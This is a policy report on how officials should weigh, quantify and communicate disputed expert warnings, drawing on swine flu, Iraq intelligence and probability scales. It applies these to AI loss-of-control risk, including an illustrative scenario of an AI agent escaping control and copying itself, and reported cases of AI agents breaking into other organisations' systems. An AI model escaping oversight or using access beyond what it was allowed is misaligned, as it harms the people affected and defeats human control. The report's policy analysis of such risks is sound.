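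Severin Field suggests that better knowledge of the basic concepts would help. It might, but the connection could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the danger. The safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine learning methods. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. At most about ten of them were safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship Field also belonged to.

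The answers support outright dismissal less than the two clusters suggest. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. An expert who says the danger is exaggerated may still want somebody to work on it, and an official who hears only that it is exaggerated will discount the warning too much.

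### Interests and present harms

AI companies and campaign groups can gain from raising alarm, and so can individuals in the AI safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor say that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment within that community. But such an interest is only a reason to check a claim more carefully, because a self-serving claim can still be true.

People can also have an interest in offering reassurance. A developer that wants to release a model gains if officials believe it is safe, and a finance minister who has praised an investment boom gains if nobody calls it a bubble. Officials who mention the motives behind warnings but never those behind reassurance are discounting only the warnings.

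Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument and recommends dismissing low-confidence, long-range forecasts. Koçak and colleagues mention job losses and misinformation as the more immediate risks such critics have in mind. Ministers have limited time, and a department that assigns its only AI experts to extinction risk can't also use them to investigate fraud. This argument about priorities could justify spending less on a distant danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is less likely. It is weakest against measures that address both kinds of risk, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents.

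### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Acting on a warning can do harm. In February 1976, laboratory tests found a new flu virus among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and more than 200 recruits had caught it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is a first-hand account of the episode. David Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency, in 1976.

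On 10 March a committee of vaccine experts recommended immunising the whole population, though one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait. Sencer argued in a memo to his superiors that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed, and announced the programme alongside the country's two most famous vaccine scientists. The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks.

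The pandemic never came. Some experts had thought the virus could infect 50 to 60 million Americans, but the Los Angeles Times' *Swine flu ‘debacle’ of 1976 is recalled* gives the final count as about 200 cases and one death. Meanwhile, doctors were finding that some vaccinated people had Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

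*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977, of whom 532 had recently received the vaccine. Some of those 532 would have become ill anyway. The researchers estimated just under one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations of adults, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. A scientific review in 2003 found about the same rate, according to CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*.

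Sencer, who lost his job over the affair, still thought 30 years later that it was better to overreact than underreact when lives were at stake. But he and Donald Millar conceded that the decision to start vaccinating based on one outbreak deserved serious debate. The absence of a pandemic doesn't settle that debate. If the chance of one was, say, 10%, a sensible precaution would have looked like a waste nine times out of ten.

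*Reflections*, the closing chapters of a study commissioned by the health secretary, makes a criticism that doesn't depend on hindsight (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Sencer had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject people. Manufacturers had to start at once, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but vaccination had no such deadline. The government could have stored the vaccine and begun vaccinating only after a second outbreak of a stated size. Leading sceptics in the states said they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of such an outbreak.

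Officials also refused to estimate how likely a pandemic was. They called it a strong possibility with an "unknown" probability, and were proud of not going further. As the summer passed without another outbreak, Ford had no earlier estimate to compare with the new evidence, and so no obvious point at which to reconsider. Russell Alexander, one of the vaccine advisers, had in effect asked Sencer what evidence would make them change course, but nobody had worked out an answer.

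### The intelligence on Iraqi weapons

In Iraq's case the warning itself was wrong, and it was stated with more certainty over time. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, described its information on Iraqi weapons as sporadic and patchy. By September its key judgements on chemical and biological weapons no longer highlighted the gaps in that information, as the parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee found in *Iraqi weapons of mass destruction intelligence and assessments* (2003). Later that month the government published a dossier to explain the threat to the public, but left out a passage saying that Saddam Hussein posed no current or imminent threat to the British mainland.

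The parliamentary committee found that nobody had put political pressure on the intelligence assessors, and that the final draft was milder than an earlier one. Caveats can evidently disappear without a minister ordering their removal. Since 2004, each assessment has had a box on its front page describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to the *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* section of the later public inquiry's report.

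The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, found an "ingrained belief" in the British government and intelligence agencies that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons. Neither the intelligence committee nor the policy officials ever examined whether Iraq might have none. Inspectors on the ground had found little, but Tony Blair, the prime minister, told the House of Commons on 18 March 2003 that the idea that Saddam had destroyed his weapons was "palpably absurd". British forces joined the invasion two days later, and nobody ever found the stockpiles. Robin Cook, a senior minister, had looked at the same information, concluded that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense, and resigned.

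In making this decision, Blair discounted a separate warning from his intelligence advisers that an invasion would increase the threat from Al Qaida. Baroness Manningham-Buller, who ran MI5 at the time, later told the inquiry that Britain's involvement had radicalised some young people. Blair said he had recognised the danger of "provoking the very thing you were trying to avoid" and had made a judgement. So he had at least considered the warning, but he had held it to a higher standard than the warning that supported his policy.

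Evidence about AI risk is easier to check than the intelligence Blair had on Iraq. Much of that intelligence came from secret informants whom few people could question, whereas AISI and outside researchers can repeat many tests of AI models. Caveats can still get lost, and the Prime Minister's press release in November 2026 omitted AISI's phrase "highly uncertain".

### The warnings people remember

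Almost every discussion of ignored experts includes *Challenger* and Covid-19, while people who argue against listening to experts point to swine flu and Iraq. Neither set of examples shows how often warnings are right.

Suppose a government receives 200 warnings over several decades, each of a different disaster with a 5% chance of happening. The experts are right about the odds, and ten of the disasters happen. If the government ignored every warning, ten public inquiries will each find an expert who was right and an official who didn't listen. Nobody will hold an inquiry into the 190 disasters that didn't happen, so someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that experts who give warnings are always right.

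Whether the government was right to ignore the warnings also depends on how much the precautions would have cost. Suppose a precaution against each disaster had cost £1 billion and would have saved £30 billion if the disaster happened. The government could have spent £200 billion on all 200 precautions and saved £300 billion from the 10 disasters that did happen, so the spending would have been worthwhile even though the other 190 precautions would have looked pointless afterwards. If each precaution had cost £2 billion, the total would have been £400 billion, and the government would have been right not to spend it, even though the warnings were just as accurate.

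### A rule for deciding

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis turns this into a rule. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a measure removes and *C* the cost of the measure. On average, the measure saves *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth taking if this is more than *C*, which means that

*p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*).

Suppose an AI disaster would cost £1,000 billion, roughly a third of Britain's annual output, and three possible measures would each remove a fifth of the risk. A fifth of £1,000 billion is £200 billion, so a measure that costs £1 billion is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above 1/200, or 0.5%. The table compares the measures for an expert who puts the probability at 1% and another who puts it at 10%.

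| Cost of the measure | Probability needed | Expert who says 1% (saves £2 billion on average) | Expert who says 10% (saves £20 billion on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 0.5% | Act | Act |
| £10 billion | 5% | Don't act | Act |
| £50 billion | 25% | Don't act | Don't act |

The experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, but they lead to different decisions only on the middle measure. A minister could adopt the cheap measure and reject the expensive one without deciding which expert is right. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because an unreliable probability can still guide a decision if every plausible figure falls on the same side of the threshold. The rule also fits their preference for policies that help even when the risk is negligible. Such a policy's other benefits justify its cost, so its threshold is zero.

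The share of the risk that a measure removes matters as much as the probability, and people argue about it far less. If the measures removed only a twentieth of the risk, the thresholds would rise to 2%, 20% and 100%. The experts would then agree to reject the £10 billion measure and disagree about the cheapest one. Some measures might increase the risk, and those would not be justified however high the probability was. Blair's advisers expected the invasion to have this effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it of restrictions on AI.

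### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every loss as money that a country could eventually earn back. That is reasonable for a collapse of the payments system but not for a permanent loss of control. People insure their homes even though the average customer pays in more than they get back, because losing a home would ruin them. Similarly, a government might sensibly pay more than the rule allows to avoid a loss it could never reverse.

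This argument has a limit. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, the threshold falls to zero and the rule justifies any measure with the slightest chance of helping, at any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. A government that accepted this reasoning would have no way to choose between two precautions if it could afford only one.

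The rule also compares only acting now with never acting, when waiting may be better than either. Suppose a minister thinks the two experts in the table are equally likely to be right. The average of their estimates is 5.5%, just enough to justify the £10 billion measure, with an expected gain of £1 billion. If a year of cheap research would show which expert is right, the minister could wait and spend the money only if the answer was 10%. Waiting would then gain £10 billion half the time, or £5 billion on average.

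That assumes all of the danger comes after the year of research. If half of it fell within that year, the measure would come too late to prevent that half, and waiting would gain nothing. In this example, the minister should wait only if less than 40% of the danger falls in the first year. AISI's directors made a similar point when they told Burnham that clear evidence of an acceleration might arrive only after it had begun. Sometimes a government can also split the measure, preparing now and taking the costly step later, as the United States could have done with its vaccine in 1976.

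Finally, the rule adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. The swine flu vaccine was meant to protect the whole country, but it gave a few hundred people a serious illness. In January 1976, before the outbreak, CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines. An official in the Surgeon General's office sent the proposal back with the handwritten note "This is not a problem." With AI, restrictions would fall heavily on the developers and users of the restricted models, while a disaster could harm people in countries that had no say in the decision. Two ministers might accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether that distribution is fair.

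### How to recognise unjustified discounting

A bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong, so the best evidence is how the decision-maker reached it. A reason written down at the time is a good start. Gavin Newsom gave his reasons for vetoing California's AI safety bill, so critics could dispute them. The US Treasury's spokesperson called the draft on an AI bubble unvetted without naming anything wrong with it, so outsiders can't tell whether senior officials had found a mistake or just disliked the conclusion.

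The reason for discounting a warning should also concern its content. The company may profit from fear, but an official who stops there hasn't checked whether the model can do what the company says. It helps if the official has written down the main assumptions and answered Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted health officials to do this in public before deciding, so that everyone could see later which assumptions had failed.

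Another sign is whether the decision-maker held reassuring claims to the same standard as alarming ones. A minister who rejects a 10% estimate because it rests on judgement should be just as suspicious of a confident statement that the risk is negligible. Officials made the reverse mistake over Iraq, when they questioned Saddam's denials closely but never properly tested their own belief that he was lying.

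Another test is whether the response depends on the cost of the measure. Someone who really puts the probability at about 1% will reject a £50 billion measure but should still consider one that costs £1 billion. If the same person rejects both for the same reason, the estimate probably had little to do with the decision. Outsiders can't yet apply most of these tests to the British government's unpublished loss-of-control scenarios.

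## How should an adviser describe a risk that experts dispute?

An adviser should name the event and the period, and give the probability in numbers as well as words. They should rate the quality of the evidence separately, and show ministers what the experts disagree about instead of blending their views into one cautious sentence. This advice comes mostly from intelligence analysis and climate science. Researchers have tested parts of it in experiments, usually on members of the public and seldom on officials, and very few concerned AI.

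### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia that year, and wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts behind the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

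Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording but not on the risk, and when no invasion came, nobody could say which of them had been wrong.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a table of five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). They had begun with eleven, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They kept "possible" for dangers whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. In Kent's list of synonyms, "we believe" means "probable" and "could" means only "possible", but AISI's directors used both in the same sentence to Burnham.

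Some of Kent's colleagues thought the table gave language a false precision. He called them "poets" and himself a "mathematician", but accepted one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chooses the word. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people in intelligence used such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the rest.

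### Three official scales

Tables like Kent's are now standard. Defence Intelligence, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, developed one in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. Its successor, the probability yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a scale that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

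| British yardstick | American standard | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: up to about 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
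| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The British scale has deliberate gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 7% has to choose between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely". The climate panel's ranges overlap, so a 3% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". As a result, a British intelligence analyst could write "unlikely" to mean 30%, and a climate scientist could use the same word to mean 3%.

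The British scale is least helpful for rare disasters, because "remote chance" covers both 4% and one in a million. It also covers both of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although the estimate for fast progress is about twelve times the estimate for slow progress. For risks this small, an adviser has to give the number.

In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates the likelihoods behind its scale with two incompatible kinds of statistics. He concludes that these likelihoods express only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis. If so, a minister should be careful about multiplying one by the cost of a disaster to estimate the expected loss.

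### When 5% is both remote and high

A 5% probability is the top of "remote chance" on the British yardstick. In the National Risk Register, it is the border between likelihood scores of 3 and 4 out of 5, and the UK government's guide to the 2026 register labels the 5–25% band "High". An official who copied a 5% estimate from an intelligence paper into the register could therefore turn a remote chance into a high likelihood without any new evidence.

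The register's labels have also been inconsistent. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* labels the same 5–25% band "highly unlikely". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* uses that label for a cyber attack on water infrastructure.

Each label is reasonable for its purpose. The yardstick runs from nearly impossible to nearly certain, and 5% is low on that scale. The register compares national emergencies with one another, and most of them are unlikely, so a 5% chance of a catastrophe is relatively high. A minister who sees the label without the scale can misjudge the risk. Writing "5% over five years" next to the label would prevent most of the confusion.

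### Do readers understand the words?

Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), tested the climate panel's probability terms on 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read statements from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each conveyed. They tended to choose figures closer to 50% than the panel intended, overestimating small risks and underestimating large ones. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of the roughly 10,000 participants read the terms as the panel meant them, rising to 40% when the terms came with numbers.

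Numbers therefore helped, but most people still got it wrong. Wide official ranges may be part of the problem. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to let authors give a narrower range when their evidence supports one, such as "likely (65–75%)".

Word choice also affects whether readers think experts agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "a small possibility" about 19%. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". This may be because people use "unlikely" in conversation to contradict someone. In a later experiment with 802 people, a numerical range of 10–33% also suggested more agreement than "unlikely"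 did. The wording made no measurable difference to how worried participants were.

British intelligence analysts express probabilities in words partly because they fear that a figure such as 55% would look too precise. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 percentage forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and rounded them to the ranges behind common official phrases. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, which shows that the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information. But the tournament's questions were resolved within months or a few years, so the result provides little evidence about whether anyone can tell a 2% chance of human extinction from a 3% chance.

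### What numbers do to officials

The best experiment on officials is *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), in which Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser asked American national security professionals to consider proposals such as a drone strike or a hostage rescue. Some participants received probability estimates in words and others in numbers.

Officials who saw numbers were less willing to support a risky action and more interested in gathering further information, though many in the profession had expected numbers to make decision-makers rash by making guesses look scientific. But when the professionals had to make estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were already the least accurate. This overconfidence is a reason to train the adviser, and perhaps to ask several people, but not to hide the figure from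 the minister.

These were hypothetical military operations, where caution usually means holding back. With AI, caution might mean restricting a product, and nobody knows whether numbers would make officials more or less inclined to do that. Agencies have also tried percentages in real work. According to a CIA history, America's Defense Intelligence Agency put them into two of its main product lines in January 1976 as an experiment.

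### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Advisers sometimes leave out their doubts because they fear that people won't listen to a source who seems unsure. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, on its own, with a numerical range, or with a sentence warning that it might be somewhat higher or lower.

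People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range barely affected their trust. An adviser who writes "between 3% and 18%" therefore probably risks losing less trust than one who writes "there is considerable uncertainty".

The participants were members of the public reading about present facts, so the results may not apply to ministers reading forecasts. Disagreement between experts may also damage trust more than a range from a single source does. In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that stating a margin of error did no harm or even helped, while telling people that experts were in conflict tended to reduce trust. An adviser on AI can't avoid the conflict, but explaining why the experts disagree makes it look less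 like confusion.

### Probability, confidence and the bin Laden raid

A probability expresses how likely an event is, while *analytic confidence* expresses how sound the basis for that judgement is and how easily new information could change it. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also give a candidate in an unfamiliar country's next election a 50% chance of winning after reading one newspaper article, but with very low confidence.

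Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference between a prediction and the confidence placed in it with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 95% of the time. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather. Confusing the two can do serious damage. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed American estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 stated levels of confidence without explaining them. American rules now forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

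In early 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. In *The Finish* (2012), the journalist Mark Bowden writes that advisers gave Obama probabilities that bin Laden was there ranging from 30% or 40% to 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. He told Obama that everyone was looking at the same evidence. People who had recently caught terrorists tended to be more certain, while those who remembered the mistake over Iraq's weapons were more doubtful.

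Obama concluded that the odds were about 50–50. He later complained to Bowden that he had received "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that this reaction confused confidence with probability. The spread of estimates showed that the evidence was open to interpretation, which was a reason for low confidence but did not make the probability 50%. Four of the figures Bowden mentions, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, average about 69%. If the raid was worth the danger only above 60%, an estimate of 69% would have justified it, but 50% would not. To prevent the same mistake, the climate panel does not let its authors write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

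Averaging is reasonable when the experts share the same evidence, as Morell said they did, but it can produce too moderate a figure when their evidence differs. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each then finds an independent clue that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Anyone who had both clues would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the average of the two estimates is still 80%. An adviser who combines experts' figures should therefore find out whether they have seen the same evidence.

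Friedman and Zeckhauser think a statement of confidence is most useful when it tells the decision-maker how far the probability might move with more information. A president with a shaky estimate of 69% that bin Laden is in a compound might wait if he could check it next week. If no better information is coming, the shakiness gives him no reason to delay. Obama ordered the raid and bin Laden was there, but that doesn't prove that the adviser who said 95% had judged the evidence best.

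### How to present a disagreement

When experts split into two groups, an adviser should give both groups' figures, and the average separately if the decision needs one. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of some AI disaster at 3% and the other half puts it at 18%. A minister who trusts both halves equally can use the average, 10.5%, in a decision, but it describes the panel poorly because nobody on it believes that figure. The national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 were split in much the same way over loss of control. Barrett and colleagues recommend pictures over text for executives, and a line with two marks on it would make the gap between the groups obvious.

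The next step is to find the assumption that separates the groups. Breaking the risk into stages helps, and Mastrandrea and colleagues advise climate scientists to judge a cause and its effect separately. Both halves of the panel might agree that there is a 30% chance of an AI agent escaping and spreading. The first half thinks people would fail to stop it in time in one case out of ten, which makes the overall risk 3% (30% × 1/10). The second half thinks they would fail in six cases out of ten, which makes it 18%. The two halves then disagree only about containment, so more research on how often agents escape would not resolve the dispute.

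The adviser can then say what observation would change each side's mind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what would change their mind, and then whether that evidence will arrive before the chance to act has passed. The briefing describes three camps: people who think AI is overhyped, people who see it as a powerful but normal technology, and people who expect systems far more capable than humans. These labels help explain an expert's perspective but are less useful in advice to a minister, because no test will show by next spring which camp is right, whereas a test might show how fast companies can shut down an agent.

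An adviser describing a disputed risk can make two opposite mistakes: presenting the two sides as equal when they aren't, which is called *false balance*, or dismissing a view because few experts hold it. The psychologist Derek Koehler found in 2016 that showing readers one comment from each side made experts seem more divided, even when the readers also saw how many experts were on each side. If nine experts put the risk at 3% and one puts it at 18%, the adviser should give those numbers. They should also give the lone expert's reason, because the majority's size is weak evidence when all nine have relied on the same argument. The engineers who objected to the *Challenger* launch were outnumbered by the people who wanted to go ahead.

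*False consensus*, a common result of drafting by committee, hides a real disagreement. In the summary of the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. A minister can't tell from that sentence whether dramatic acceleration has a 2% or a 50% chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest asking each author to write down an estimate before the group discusses the question, since groups tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it.

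### Framing

Logically equivalent descriptions can lead to different choices. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% chose the first programme over a gamble when it was described as certain to save 200 people, but 22% did when it was described as certain to leave 400 people dead.

Researchers have also tested how the public responds to different descriptions of AI risk. In a 2026 trial, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, compared how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental damage scored highest on its index, at 100, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential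 risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

These findings can help a campaign collect petition signatures, but they are a bad guide to briefing a minister, whose job includes planning for dangers that don't inspire protests. The campaign group ControlAI has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support its cause while talking openly about extinction, so the subject evidently doesn't put off every politician. There was no comparison group, however, and a different message might have persuaded more of them.

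The few experiments on officials suggest that experience doesn't protect them from framing. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Framing strongly affected the politicians' attitude to risk, and they were more attached than ordinary citizens to whichever policy the researchers called the status quo. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri found that framing also affected staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The staff also misread data that conflicted with their political views, though discussing a problem with colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases.

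An adviser can partly correct for framing by stating both the chance that the disaster happens and the chance that it doesn't (10% and 90%, for example), as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend. Attachment to the status quo is harder to deal with, but it may help to list "do nothing new" as one option among several, with its own drawbacks and risks, so that it looks like a decision.

### A worked example

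Here is an invented paragraph of the kind that might reach a minister after several rounds of clearance:

> There is a serious possibility that advanced AI systems will escape human control in the coming years, and the consequences could be catastrophic. Experts disagree about the scale of the risk, which remains highly uncertain. Ministers may wish to keep it under close review.

Nobody could object to it or act on it. The note below is a possible replacement. **All its figures and dates are illustrative**, including the experts' estimates.

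> **Should the law require shutdown plans for AI agents? Decision needed by 30 April 2027**<br>
> *Claim:* An AI agent escapes its developer's control, copies itself to outside computers and does at least £1 billion of damage in Britain before people stop it. If this happened, we would expect about £20 billion of damage on average.<br>
> *Period and range:* We estimate a 10% chance that this happens by the end of 2031, five years from the start of the period, and a 90% chance that it does not. Half of the experts we asked put the chance at about 3%, and half at about 18%.<br>
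> *Confidence:* We have low confidence in our estimate because we know of only one smaller escape, and nobody has tested how quickly companies could shut down an agent that had spread.<br>
> *Reason for disagreement:* Both groups see a 30% chance that an agent escapes and spreads. The first group thinks people would fail to stop it in time in one case in ten, and the second in six cases in ten. An exercise with a harmless agent would test this. A good result would lower our estimate to about 7%, and a bad one would raise it to about 16%.<br>
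> *Warning signs:* An agent stays outside its developer's control for more than a day, or a developer cannot account for every running copy of a model. Either should bring the decision forward.<br>
> *Options:* The government could (1) do nothing new and accept the present risk, (2) run the exercise in February for £5 million, or (3) require tested shutdown plans by law, which would cost £500 million over five years and remove about a third of the risk.<br>
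> *Date:* We recommend starting option 2 now and deciding on option 3 by 30 April, the last day to add it to the current bill.

The table explains the changes.

| Element | In the vague paragraph | What the note changes, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "escape human control" | Sets a minimum amount of damage, so that a brief, harmless escape doesn't count |
| Period | "in the coming years" | Gives an end date that matches the risk register's five years for accidents |
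| Range | "serious possibility", "could" | Gives both groups' figures, an average and the chance that nothing happens |
| Confidence | "significant uncertainty" | Rates the evidence in a separate sentence and says what is missing |
| Disagreement | "Experts disagree" | Names the one assumption that divides them and a way to test it |
| Warning signs | None | Lists events that officials could recognise and ties them to the decision |
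| Options | "keep under close review" | Gives the minister something to choose, with costs, and includes doing nothing |
| Date | None | Explains when waiting would become a decision by default |

The adviser gets the 7% and 16% by asking how each group expects the exercise to go. Suppose a good result is 90% likely if the first group is right and 30% likely if the second is. The adviser starts by trusting both equally. After a good result, the first group deserves 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, of the adviser's trust, and the new estimate is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 18%, or about 7%. The same method gives about 16% after a bad result. A minister can use these figures more easily than the phrase "low confidence" because they show how much she might learn by waiting until April.

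It also shows whether the exercise could change her decision. By the usual cost-benefit rule, a law that costs £500 million and removes a third of a £20 billion loss is worth passing if the probability of that loss is above 7.5%. The present estimate is above that threshold. A good result would lower it to just below 7.5%, and a bad result would raise it to well above.

The note may look more scientific than it is, because both the 30% and the share of the risk that shutdown plans would remove are judgements. An adviser who cannot defend such figures should follow Kent and write that the event is possible but that nobody can give odds. They could still tell the minister that the law makes sense if she thinks the chance is more than about one in thirteen, so that she knows what she has to judge.

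A private secretary may cut the note to two lines, so the adviser should decide in advance what those lines will be: "About 10% over five years, though expert estimates range from 3% to 18%. Confidence is low, and a decision is due by 30 April." American analysts must put their main message first for a similar reason.

### Yugoslavia again

In October 1990, American intelligence agencies produced another estimate about Yugoslavia, this time predicting that its federal system would no longer exist within a year and that the country would probably break up within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following June, and war followed. A CIA account describes the estimate as "unambiguously direct" and notes that no agency dissented. The estimate had no apparent effect on American policy.

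## Which arrangements help warnings get a hearing?

Clear writing wasn't enough to get the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia a hearing, but better rules might help a warning that officials would otherwise ignore. A law can require officials to answer a warning, let the public see it, or protect the person who gives it. Hardly anyone has tested such rules on AI, so most of the evidence comes from pandemics, diplomacy, economics and transport.

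### The EU's qualified alerts

The European Union's AI Act gives outside scientists a formal way to warn regulators. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, has appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel. *Article 90* of the Act lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons.

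*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for alerts. Members can start work on an alert at any time, but a majority of the whole panel (31 of 60 members) must vote to send it. The AI Office then has two weeks to close the alert or use its powers, which include demanding documents from the developer, testing the model, and asking the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The two weeks begin only once the alert is complete, and the office can delay the start by asking for more information.

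The AI Office has to make a decision on an alert, but it doesn't have to act against the risk. Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90, which is binding, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but the Act doesn't require it to give reasons when it closes an alert.

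Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models for a year from August 2025, until its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so there was nobody to send an alert for the first ten months of that period.

By the end of November 2026, there was no public record of the panel issuing an alert. The panel has had some influence in other ways. It held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members have since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents were already public,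 so the AI Office didn't need an alert to learn of them. An alert would matter more if panel members knew of a danger that officials had missed. The regulation doesn't list alerts among the things that must be made public, so outsiders might never hear of one.

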